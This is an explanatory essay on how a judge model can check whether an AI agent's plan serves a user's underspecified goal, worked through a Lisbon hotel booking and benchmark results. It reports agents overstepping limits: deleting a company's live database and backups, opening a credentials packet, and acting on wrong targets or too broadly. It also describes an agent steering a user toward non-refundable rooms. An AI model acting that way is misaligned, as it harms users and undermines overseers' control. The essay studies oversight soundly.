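# How a machine judge can decide whether a task plan serves the user's goal

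## What is the judge asked to decide, and why is the request not enough?

A software agent, in the current sense, is a language model connected to tools. It can open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and pay for things on someone's behalf, and people usually tell it what to do in a sentence or two of ordinary language. Some of its actions are hard to undo, so some developers add a second program, a judge, which approves, rejects or queries what the agent proposes or has done. The judge, usually also a language model, has to decide whether a plan serves the goal behind the user's request. Plan fidelity is the degree to which a plan serves that goal.

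Suppose a user asks an agent, "Book a hotel near the conference in Lisbon for its three nights, under 450 euros." The agent returns a plan to book a non-refundable room at 140 euros a night, or 420 euros for the stay, plus 36 euros in taxes and fees.

Whether the plan is good depends on details the request leaves out. The plan is 30 euros under the 450-euro limit if the user meant the advertised room rate, but six euros over if they meant the total bill, which is 456 euros. The request also doesn't specify whether "near" means a ten-minute walk or a few metro stops, and it doesn't mention cancellation. A speaker with a confirmed slot may be glad of the cheaper rate, but someone still waiting for a visa could lose the whole 456 euros if they have to cancel.

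If we treat these as three yes-or-no questions, the same fifteen words could come from any of eight goals. If a wrong answer to any one question makes the plan fail, the plan serves exactly one of the eight. Some of these goals are more likely than others, and much of the judge's work is identifying the likely ones.

### From the request to the booking

The user has a goal and writes a request that conveys part of it. The agent reads the request along with any context it has, such as a calendar, earlier messages or web pages, and proposes a plan, which may be a single action or a full list of steps. The judge compares the plan with the request before the agent carries it out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a judge that sits between the agent's proposal and the tool that would execute it. This judge can block the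 action and ask the user to confirm or clarify. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a judge already in use in Google's browser, where it vets each of the agent's actions.

The judge receives the user's request, some context and the agent's proposal, but not the user's goal, which it must infer.

### A plan, a step or a finished run

The evidence available to a judge depends on when it evaluates the task, and a judge of finished runs has the most. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that work through a screen. It uses the screenshots and the full history of actions to answer the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" For the Lisbon booking, such a judge could check the total, the address and the cancellation terms on the confirmation page. Its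 verdict would be useful for grading or training agents, but it would come too late to help this user, who would already have paid.

A judge of single steps decides earlier and with less information. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, give their judge the instruction, the history so far, the current screen and one proposed action. The action counts as aligned if it serves the user's instruction (and not, say, a malicious one planted in a web page), has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. It need not be the best action available. The judge has to predict the consequences because the action has not been taken yet. When the agent is about to press "pay", a step judge may well have the 36 euros of taxes on the screen in front of it. Ten steps earlier, when the agent sorts hotels by price, the judge has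 nothing to object to, because a good booking can start the same way as a bad one.

A judge of whole plans sees every step before any of them has been carried out. If a plan has the agent paying for a non-refundable room before checking the conference dates, the judge can send it back while nothing has been booked. But the judge has no confirmation page to inspect, and often no checkout page either, so it has to rely on the agent's own account of what it will do and what that will cost. If the agent had left the taxes out of its plan, the judge could not have caught the omission without the background information that hotel prices often exclude them.

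Most of the published evidence on language-model judges concerns steps or finished runs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, sorted 38 studies by when the check happens and found 15 that check before execution, 8 that check during it and 6 that check afterwards. But most of the 15 need a finite workflow fixed in advance, and they typically test it against a rule in formal logic, such as that authentication must precede access to data. Such a rule is very different from a user's requirement like "near the conference". The studies in which a language model does the judging fall mostly among the 6.

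A practical reason for the gap is that many agents never write down a plan. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang et al. (2025) designed separate judges for plan quality, plan adherence and goal fulfilment. They could run the plan judges on only one of their three datasets because the agents in the other two left no visible plan. She et al. also needed plans, so they had a language model reconstruct them from the recorded actions.

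The nearest thing to a direct test comes from household robotics. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had language models read whole sequences of actions, without a simulator or images, and flag redundant, contradictory or missing steps. The sequences were recordings of people operating a simulated household, though, and the goals were on the scale of setting a dinner table. The test did not cover whether the person wanted something that the goal left unmentioned.

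### When is a request underspecified?

She and her colleagues call a request underspecified when its words and the available context together do not uniquely determine the intended sequence of actions. Underspecification differs from linguistic ambiguity because it depends on context. The word "bat" has two meanings wherever it occurs, but the same request can be sufficient in one situation and underspecified in another.

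The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which has one clear meaning but doesn't specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. It should be cooked if the order was placed at a restaurant, but it can be raw if the order was placed at a butcher's. An assistant who is sent the same words and might go to either place can't tell from the words alone whether the meat should be cooked.

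By this standard, none of the three gaps in the Lisbon request is an ambiguity in the linguist's sense. "Under 450 euros" is general because it leaves open whether tax is included, much as "aunt" leaves open whose sister she is. "Near" is vague because it has borderline cases. Cancellation is not mentioned. The judge still has to deal with all three. If it also has the travel policy of the user's employer, and that policy includes taxes in hotel limits and requires refundable rates, the request is nearly complete and the plan fails on both points. If the judge has only the request, it may not even know which conference the user means. The judge and the agent may have different context, so a request can be sufficient for one and insufficient for the other.

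Papers use the word "underspecification" differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that blurs or removes parts of 48 tasks, uses it for both ambiguous and missing information. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, uses it only for missing information and treats requests with several valid readings as a separate type. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that competing readings are present in the request, whereas missing information "leaves no such trace". That difference holds under either usage. By rereading the Lisbon request, a judge may notice that "near" is ambiguous, but it can't discover the missing requirement "refundable".

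A request is underspecified when it and the available context don't settle what should be done. The necessary information may be missing, or it may be ambiguous, allowing several readings. This broad definition is more useful to a judge than a narrower one because both kinds of gap require a decision that the wording leaves open.

The uniqueness requirement in She and colleagues' definition is too strong if taken literally, because it would make almost every request underspecified. A dozen rooms in Lisbon may suit a user who does not mind which one the agent picks. *LHAW* removes information from a task, runs agents on what remains, and classes the gap as outcome-critical, divergent or benign according to how the agents behave and the final states they reach. A gap is outcome-critical if agents consistently fail without the missing information. The equivalent test for a judge is whether filling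 the gap differently would change the verdict. The tax question meets that test, unlike the choice between two similar rooms on the same street.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two mistakes. A false approval lets through a plan that does not serve the goal. A false rejection blocks one that does. Suppose a judge rules on 100 plans, and the users who made the requests then reveal which plans they would have wanted:

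| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan serves the goal | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Plan does not serve the goal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge approves 10 bad plans (false approvals) and rejects 5 good ones (false rejections). If the aim is to catch bad plans, recall is the share of bad plans that the judge rejects, which is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Precision is the share of rejected plans that are actually bad, which is 10 out of 15, or 67%.

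The judge and the users agree on 85 plans out of 100, which sounds respectable until one notices that a judge that approved everything would score 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if each side handed out verdicts at random in its usual proportions:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so kappa is 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48. Kappa is 0 for the judge that approves everything and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) describe two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart traces and also agree on 85% of them. Their kappa is higher, at 0.69, because "abnormal" was a common verdict and chance alone would have produced less agreement. When one class is rare, raw agreement mostly reflects the easy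 cases.

Kappa can also show that a question is hard for people. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare? (2026)* had two annotators decide whether an agent followed its declared plan in each of 100 runs in a simulated household. Kappa was 0.42 for one model's runs and 0.19 for another's, though the second subset had only 18 runs. So even after a judge has approved a plan, it may be unclear whether the agent followed it.

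Papers differ in what they call a "positive". Ning and colleagues, She and colleagues, and Hariharan and colleagues try to detect bad actions, so a positive is a bad action and a false positive is an acceptable action that the judge flagged. Rosset and colleagues try to verify success, so a positive is a success and a false positive is a failure that the judge passed. The table above has a false positive rate of 6% under the first convention (5 of 80) and 50% under the second (10 of 20). "False approval" and "false rejection" mean the same under both conventions.

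### Inferring too little, inferring too much

When a request is underspecified, a judge can wrongly approve a plan because it infers too little about what the user wants, or wrongly reject one because it infers too much. A judge that checks the plan only against the words of the request approves a hotel in Lisbon for three nights at 420 euros, and the user then discovers a charge of 456 euros and no way to cancel. A judge that infers too much assumes the user must have free cancellation, breakfast and a hotel next door to the venue, and rejects a room the user would gladly have taken. Rosset and colleagues call such invented requirements "phantom criteria" when they appear in a list of scoring criteria.

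Both failures show up in tests. Ning and colleagues ran two earlier step judges on 2,264 actions, 1,000 of them misaligned. Depending on the underlying model, between 47% and 61% of the actions these judges flagged were misaligned. If the judges had flagged every action, 44% of the flags would have been correct.

She and colleagues measured the opposite failure, on tasks chosen because the agent lacked necessary information. A language model simply told to judge each action passed 44.3% of the misaligned runs, averaged over 11 models, and intervened in 10.9% of the aligned ones. Their own judge, which among other things checks whether the context leaves more than one justifiable action, passed only 2.1% of the misaligned runs but intervened in 14.5% of the aligned ones. The test had only 34 aligned runs, so the increase in interventions could be noise. A real increase would matter, because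 at those rates the judge would catch nearly all of the 20 bad plans among the hundred above but also block about 12 of the 80 good ones, so more than a third of its rejections would be mistakes.

A more capable model does not remove the tension. When Rosset and colleagues replaced the model inside an older judge of finished runs with a newer one, its false approvals on one dataset fell from 45% to 10%, but its false rejections rose from 24% to 44%. Kappa improved only from 0.31 to 0.43. Much of the change came from the judge becoming stricter, which reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Reducing both requires better information about what the user wants. For example, a judge can't tell from a stricter reading of "under 450 euros" whether the user was counting the tax.

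## Which goal should count: the words, the intention or the user's interests?

A person can ask for one thing, mean another and be better off with a third. The judge's verdict on the Lisbon plan depends on which of these it treats as the goal.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values. Gabriel was writing about AI in general, but the list works well as a set of standards for a judge.

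### Five verdicts on one hotel

Under a literal standard, the judge approves the plan, because the advertised price is below the limit and the request doesn't mention refunds. Gabriel warns against literalism with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Even a literal judge has to interpret the request, because it doesn't specify which price the limit applies to.

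If expressed intention is the standard, the judge has to work out what the user meant by 450 euros. Someone who names one figure for a whole stay probably means the total bill, and the plan's total is six euros over that limit, so it fails. The user's intention about refunds is harder to determine. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial and which people fill in later. The user may never have thought about cancelling, and so may have no intention about refunds for the judge to find.

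Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. A judge that relies on them would approve a non-refundable booking if the user chose that rate on each of their last five trips. But many different sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour, a problem Gabriel calls degeneracy, following earlier work on learning goals from behaviour. The user may have booked five non-refundable rooms because their dates were firm, their budget was tight or the website put the refundable rates at the bottom of the page. Past choices are also a poor guide to situations the user has never been in, so the judge can learn little from five domestic trips about one that depends on a visa. People also adapt to what they can get. An employee who stopped looking at refundable rooms after their employer refused to pay for them has not shown that they like risk. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*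 (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

Informed preferences are what the user would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. Someone with a pending visa would probably reject the plan if they knew the cancellation terms. A speaker with a confirmed slot who meant 450 euros as the total might still accept it after learning that the next-cheapest hotel was forty minutes away. So this standard can approve a plan that breaks the user's own limit. Gabriel is concerned that the judge must correct the preferences it observes but can't determine from observation alone how to correct them.

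The last of the five is the user's interest or wellbeing, meaning what is objectively best for them. Six euros will hardly affect anyone's wellbeing, so the judge would give little weight to the limit and more to the risk of losing the whole payment. It might also have to consider whether an exhausted user should be going to Lisbon at all. Gabriel sees merit in this standard because a system that followed it would not help people harm themselves. But people can benefit from things they aren't entitled to. A student discount that the user doesn't qualify for would save them money, and a judge that considered only their interests would have no reason to object.

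That gap leads Gabriel to the sixth option, values, under which the agent does what it morally ought to do. In a hotel booking, values mostly limit what the plan may do to other people, such as the hotel's owner or the employer who pays.

### Why a longer request would not settle it

Writing more may never fully close the gap between a user's words and intention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective that people give an AI system to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Such contracts usually, and perhaps necessarily, fail to specify the intended behaviour in every situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would have to define the right action for every possible situation, and there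 are too many to list.

Suppose the Lisbon user adds "including tax" and "refundable". The request still doesn't specify what the agent should do if the only refundable room costs 470 euros, or if a refundable room costs 300 euros but has a shared bathroom. Each new condition can conflict with the others, and the user would also have to rank them.

Incomplete contracts between people still work because customs, laws and shared expectations supply the terms nobody wrote down. A human travel agent given the same fifteen words would not book a bed in a dormitory, and would probably mention the taxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can use these sources to fill gaps in a contract, as people do. If they are right, a judge that considers only what the user had in mind will miss terms the user relied on without thinking about them.

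People don't share all their norms. American shops usually display prices without sales tax, while Portuguese shops include it, so an American and a Portuguese traveller who both type "under 450 euros" could mean different totals. A judge may apply whichever custom was more common in its training data, and the user may not find out until they see the bill.

A document by the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. An article in Lawfare objects, "Whose ethics, though?", and describes the document's values, such as individual privacy and self-determination, as those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. When assessing a booking, a judge with a similar bias might favour the traveller's own convenience even if the traveller would think it obvious to stay with the rest of their delegation.

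Models can learn local norms to some extent. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned models on data from particular Reddit communities and got outputs that those communities preferred. It also describes a proposal to let people adapt models as long as they don't break certain community rules. With either approach, a judge would still have to work out which community's norms a particular user has in mind, since most people belong to several communities.

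### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how their models should interpret users' requests. The guidance covers the models' behaviour in general, including when they act as agents. A judge that defines the user's goal differently could reject plans that the developer trained the agent to make.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) separates several things that Anthropic's models should attend to. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the person asks for, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". Final goals are the deeper motives behind the request. Background desiderata are implicit standards the response should meet. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug wants that bug fixed, probably wants the whole program to work, and probably wants the code to stay in the same programming language. In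 the Lisbon case, the immediate desire is a room, the final goal is presumably to attend the conference, and a bill without surprises would be a background desideratum.

Askell and colleagues add that users might not mention their background desiderata even if asked to spell out their final goals. A judge therefore can't count on an open question such as "What matters to you about this trip?" to reveal these standards. It has to identify a possible standard first and then ask about it specifically.

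Under the constitution, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their wellbeing without being paternalistic. It should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If it notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but need not fix them. A judge could treat the non-refundable rate the same way, by telling the user about it and leaving the plan as it is.

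OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well where instructions give no guidance. Instructions are still usually the clearest signal of what people value. The foundation of the revised Spec is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

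The revised Spec also gives informed preferences a limited role. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, and also any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to information they lack. For example, it can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. By this reasoning, a judge that predicts the Lisbon user would want a refundable room has good reason to mention the cancellation terms but no authority to switch the booking.

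OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a reason for this kind of restraint. It argues that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. The same worry applies on a smaller scale to a judge that enforces its own idea of a user's wellbeing.

These documents may not help much in a close case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in a difficult case. Anthropic's "neither too literally nor too liberally" has a similar weakness. Hardly anyone would defend either extreme, and two people who accept the phrase can still disagree about whether the 36 euros of taxes and fees should rule out the plan.

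### A reasonable user or this user?

Both developers tell their models to focus on the person who made the request. The revised Spec has a new subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand someone's intentions. Researchers who study judges often use a more general test, such as the "reasonable user" question of Rosset and colleagues.

The two tests give different results when the user is unusual. Suppose the hotel is 800 metres from the venue, up a steep street. A reasonable user would call that near, but this user walks with a cane, so the general test produces a false approval. It can also produce a false rejection. Most people with a pending visa would want a refundable room, but this user may have insurance that pays out if the visa is refused, and may prefer the cheaper rate.

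A judge can apply the reasonable-user test without private information, and outside raters can check the result. The test is also hard to outperform when the judge knows little about the user. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who type the Lisbon request mean the total bill. A judge that assumes they all do will be right 70% of the time, so guessing each user's meaning from their history is better only if more than 70% of those guesses are right. A few old bookings may not be enough for that. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI wants models to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request.

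Still, the goal belongs to this user. The reasonable user is a useful stand-in when the judge has little other evidence, but good evidence about the actual person should take precedence.

### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that AI systems should not be aligned with preferences themselves. On its account, people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things and can serve as proxies for them.

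Learning the reason for a preference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the user chose refundable rooms on three earlier trips because each time they were waiting for a visa, and they now have one that covers Lisbon. A judge that has learned this reason can accept the non-refundable room, which it would reject if it had learned only the preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to distinguish "goodness-of-a-kind" preferences from all-things-considered ones. A user may think a hotel with a pool is a better hotel but still want the plain one beside the venue for this trip. A judge that relied on the user's star ratings of past hotels could wrongly favor the one with the pool.

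Preferences can also change during the interaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining alignment as only satisfying expressed preferences fails to distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. For example, an agent might show the user only non-refundable rooms until they agreed to one. Their explicit "yes" would give the judge only weak evidence of what they wanted when they made the request.

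*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers the partial reply that a reward function, which scores outcomes or behaviour, need not represent preferences. It can accommodate any of the targets on Gabriel's list and encode any desired behaviour, although it may not be the best way to encode norms. For some behaviour, the score may have to depend on earlier events as well as the present state. Under a norm such as "ask before paying", a paid booking is acceptable only if the agent asked first.

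This reply shows that a judge can score plans without assuming that only preferences matter. It leaves open what the scores should measure, which is the more important part of the objection. For something as small as a single hotel booking, though, the choice may make little practical difference. Preferences are usually a decent proxy for the user's values there, as long as the judge doesn't apply an old preference where the reason for it no longer holds.

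### What the judge has to infer

Each standard gives the judge a different set of facts to establish:

| Standard | What the judge must infer | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | The ordinary meaning of "near" and "under 450 euros" | The request and common usage |
| Expressed intention | Which reading the user had in mind, and what they took for granted | The conversation, the user's situation and the norms they rely on |
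| Revealed preference | Why the user made earlier choices, and whether those reasons apply to this trip | Past bookings and the options available at the time |
| Informed preference | Which facts the user lacks, and how they would choose if they knew them | The full price, the cancellation terms and the user's priorities |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is good for the user, and how far the judge may act on it | The user's health, finances and wider plans |

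Few people would give a hotel-booking agent the information in the last row. A judge that followed the two developers' guidance would mostly try to infer the user's expressed intention, with past behaviour as one source of evidence. It would use informed preferences to decide what to tell the user before the agent pays.

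## What kinds of information do requests leave out, and what goes wrong for each kind?

A judge has to find what a request left open before it can infer what the user meant. Huang and colleagues sort these gaps by whether the lost information concerns the goal, the context or the constraints. The goal is the result the user wants, including what counts as finished. Context is what the agent needs to produce that result, such as the right file, person or source. Constraints specify what the agent may open or change, what needs approval and what it must leave alone. Each can be ambiguous or missing, so there are six kinds of gap.

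In one of their tasks, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some prohibitions, but no task. She and colleagues give a more ordinary example of an unclear goal, in which a user tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests. The agent pays overdue tickets, though the user might have wanted to reject them or just hear about them.

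*LHAW* uses four categories: goals, constraints, inputs and context. Inputs are data sources, locations and identifiers, which Huang and colleagues count as context. In *LHAW*, context means background knowledge, such as jargon, business rules and conventions. *LHAW* also defines constraints more broadly, including price limits, date ranges and methods, whereas those of Huang and colleagues are mostly permissions and prohibitions. For example, *LHAW* treats "under $500" as a constraint and the convention that amounts are in US dollars as context.

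The gaps in the Lisbon request fall mostly under constraints:

| What the request leaves open | Huang and colleagues | *LHAW* |
|---|---|---|
| Which conference the user means | Context; missing if the judge has no calendar, ambiguous if the calendar shows two in Lisbon | Context |
| How many people will stay in the room | Context, missing | Context |
| Whether "under 450 euros" includes taxes | Constraint, ambiguous | Constraint, settled by a convention that counts as context |
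| How far away "near" allows | Goal or constraint, ambiguous | Constraint |
| Whether the user must be able to cancel | Constraint, missing | Constraint |

The boundaries between these kinds of information are rough. "Near", for example, describes the result the user wants but also limits the agent's search. The goal is fairly clear, because "book" means making a reservation. "Sort out my hotel for Lisbon" would leave it unclear whether the agent should pay for a room or send back a list of hotels.

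*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what people leave out when they ask agents to search the literature and write long reports. The study collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and compared each first question with the researcher's revised version after seeing an answer. Of the 176 final questions that contained something new, 45% added scope, such as a period or a place, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer. Three people are a small sample, and the method can't detect a gap that the researcher never noticed.

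Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. For most agents and benchmarks, removing the scope or the technical terms made the agents' reports cover significantly less of what the original question required. Removing preferences usually did less damage. The citations stayed about as accurate as before, even when all of this information was removed at once. So a judge that only checked whether the sources supported the claims could pass a report that answered the wrong question.

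### Seven versions of each task

AM-Bench, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, compares all six kinds of gap on the same 48 tasks. The tasks are adapted from two earlier benchmarks of terminal and workflow tasks, and include scheduling meetings, compiling sales reports and setting up servers. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, which a language model drafted and the researchers reviewed.

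The study tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and carry out its tool calls. With three runs for each combination, there were 20,160 runs in total, or 2,880 for each of the seven information conditions. If an agent asked a question, nobody answered it.

Each run gets two scores. Completion means that the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. Compliance means that it broke none of the constraints in the complete version, including any missing from the agent's own version. A run succeeds only if it passes both. The last two columns show how often agents asked for clarification and the estimated success rate if someone had answered.

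| Information given | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
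| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the goal was unclear, agents mostly failed to finish. This is partly the right behavior, since an agent with no task should stop, but an agent can stop without asking for clarification. For one pairing of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished without breaking a rule, and the agent asked for clarification in only 55 of them.

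Unclear context also left most tasks unfinished, and it was the most expensive kind of gap. Agents used about 174,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 when they had complete information. (A token is a short piece of text, and developers usually pay by the token.) Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

When constraints were unclear, agents still finished about as often as they did with complete information, but they broke rules. With constraints missing, they completed 77.5% of runs, but none succeeded because every completed run broke at least one rule.

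Suppose a judge approves every finished run that produced the required output. More than 99% of its approvals would be correct when the request is complete, but all of them would be wrong when the request leaves out constraints. The finished work would look the same to this judge in both cases.

### Why the estimates favour unfinished work

Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answers without simulating a user. When the agent asked a question during a run, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, if the model and harness succeeded in two of their three runs on the complete version, a run with a question counted as two-thirds of a success. Runs without a question kept their original result.

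Under this estimate, success with a missing goal rises by 24 percentage points, but with a missing constraint it rises by only 3. It would be easy to conclude that answers about constraints are of little use. The numbers point to another cause. Among runs in which the agent asked, the estimate turns a failure into a success about 76% of the time for missing goals and 65% of the time for missing constraints. The larger difference is in how often agents asked, which was 31.8% of runs for missing goals and 4.9% for missing constraints:

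- Missing goal: 0.318 × 0.76 ≈ 0.24
- Missing constraint: 0.049 × 0.65 ≈ 0.03

If agents had asked about missing constraints as often as they asked about missing goals, and the 65% figure had stayed the same, the gain would have been about 21 points. The estimated gain is mostly in unfinished work because that is where agents asked.

This pattern probably arises because an agent can't get far without knowing what to produce, but can carry on without knowing that something is prohibited. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* adds that users rarely know what the model lacks, and that a model can silently assume a value instead of asking and still give a confident answer. In that case, neither the user nor the model has a reason to bring up the missing information.

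The estimates are also generous. They assume that one question recovers everything the request left out, but a user who is asked "Which format would you like?" is unlikely to mention a folder that the agent must not open. They also ignore any rule the agent broke before it asked, as if an agent that paid for a hotel room and then asked about refunds would get the money back.

### Could the agents have known the rules?

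The 0% is less damning than it looks, given the tasks. In one, the agent must find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. Under the complete request, the agent may not open protected profiles or validation packets. According to its description, the packet tool exposes credentials and is not needed.

The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition, and the tool's description now offers "the complete validation packet for this task". The request also adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction and opens the packet fails the compliance check, because it has broken a rule that appears only in the hidden specification.

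The guidelines for building the variants allowed this kind of encouragement in other tasks too. The agents had no fair way to discover such a rule, so a score near zero is largely a result of the design. It still shows that finishing a task is no evidence that the agent respected the user's limits, but it doesn't show that agents ignore limits a sensible person would have inferred.

The row for ambiguous constraints is a fairer test. In that version of the meeting task, the agent must decide whether it needs the readiness profile, and it must not retrieve material that clearly contains secrets. Agents complied in 46.6% of runs, and more than half of the completed runs broke a rule. Even in this version, the descriptions present the restricted tools as part of the normal submission, so an agent might open the packet in good faith. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested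 agents on unstated constraints that they could discover by exploring. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios.

The meeting task shows what a judge would need, although Huang and colleagues did not test one. A judge with only the request and tool descriptions the agent had would probably approve opening the packet, for the same reasons the agent opened it. It could object if it had the organisation's access policy or could see that the packet contained credentials. When a request omits a constraint, a second model is therefore most useful if it has information the agent lacks.

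Likewise, a judge can enforce an employer's travel policy in the Lisbon case only if it has a copy. But many missing constraints are less arbitrary than a ban on a particular file. A judge may be able to use general knowledge, such as that people sometimes cancel trips and that some travelers need visas, to identify a possible gap even when the request doesn't hint at it.

### Wrong targets and careless actions

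Missing context can do worse harm than wasting effort if it leads the agent to act on the wrong thing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. They mention a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a company's test system, deleted the company's live database and backups.

The benchmark UnderSpecBench has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service, based on documented incidents, security flaws or the known behaviour of tools. The researchers varied each instruction in three ways: four levels of clarity about what the user intended, four levels of clarity about which object the agent should act on, and two levels of possible damage. That makes 32 wordings per family and 2,208 in all. The files, tools and correct action stayed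 the same within each family.

The test covered five combinations of model and harness, with no human approving individual actions. A program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent acted on any object other than the intended one, and an over-broad action if the agent did more than the task required. A run could have both faults. Depending on the combination, agents acted on a wrong target in 13% to 32% of all runs and acted too broadly in 25% to 44%.

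In many runs the agent took no action. When it did act, it made at least one of the two errors 56% to 68% of the time. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this range as a share of all runs; the correct figure for all runs is 27% to 46%. The next table covers only the runs in which the agent acted, and compares either the clearest wording with the least clear or low possible damage with high.

| What changed | Correct and no broader than needed | Wrong target | Over-broad action |
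|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Clarity of the intent | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible damage | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets did the most harm. When a phrase like "the old one" could refer to several objects, agents tended to pick a plausible one and act on it. They handled vague intent better, and Ji and colleagues argue that an agent can recover from weak wording if only one object fits. The comparison is imperfect because the requests with less clear intent also included hints that the agent was working on a live system. Vagueness also doesn't explain every error. When the target was named exactly, the agent's actions were still too broad in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted.

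The last row may be the most useful for designing a judge. A careful person would hesitate before an action that could damage a shared system beyond repair, but the agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was low and in 64.0% when it was high. Their error rates hardly changed either. This manipulation was weaker than the other two because it had only two levels of damage, but the results barely changed for any of the five combinations. Several of the models were small, and stronger models might be more careful.

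If agents don't adjust for possible damage, the judge has to. Suppose the user's calendar shows two conferences in Lisbon in the same month, and the agent picks one and books a room for it. If cancellation is free, a wrong guess wastes a few minutes of the user's time. If the room is non-refundable, it costs 456 euros. The request leaves out the same information in both cases, but the judge should require much better evidence of which conference the user meant before it approves the non-refundable booking.

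### Which gaps change the outcome?

The Lisbon request doesn't mention the floor, the curtains or the brand of soap. A judge that stopped over every such gap would never approve a booking, so it needs a way to pick out the few that matter.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their instructions leave out. They drew up 60 requirements for three kinds of application, including a travel adviser, and kept only those that at least one of three people considered important. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement in more than 98% of outputs. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations.

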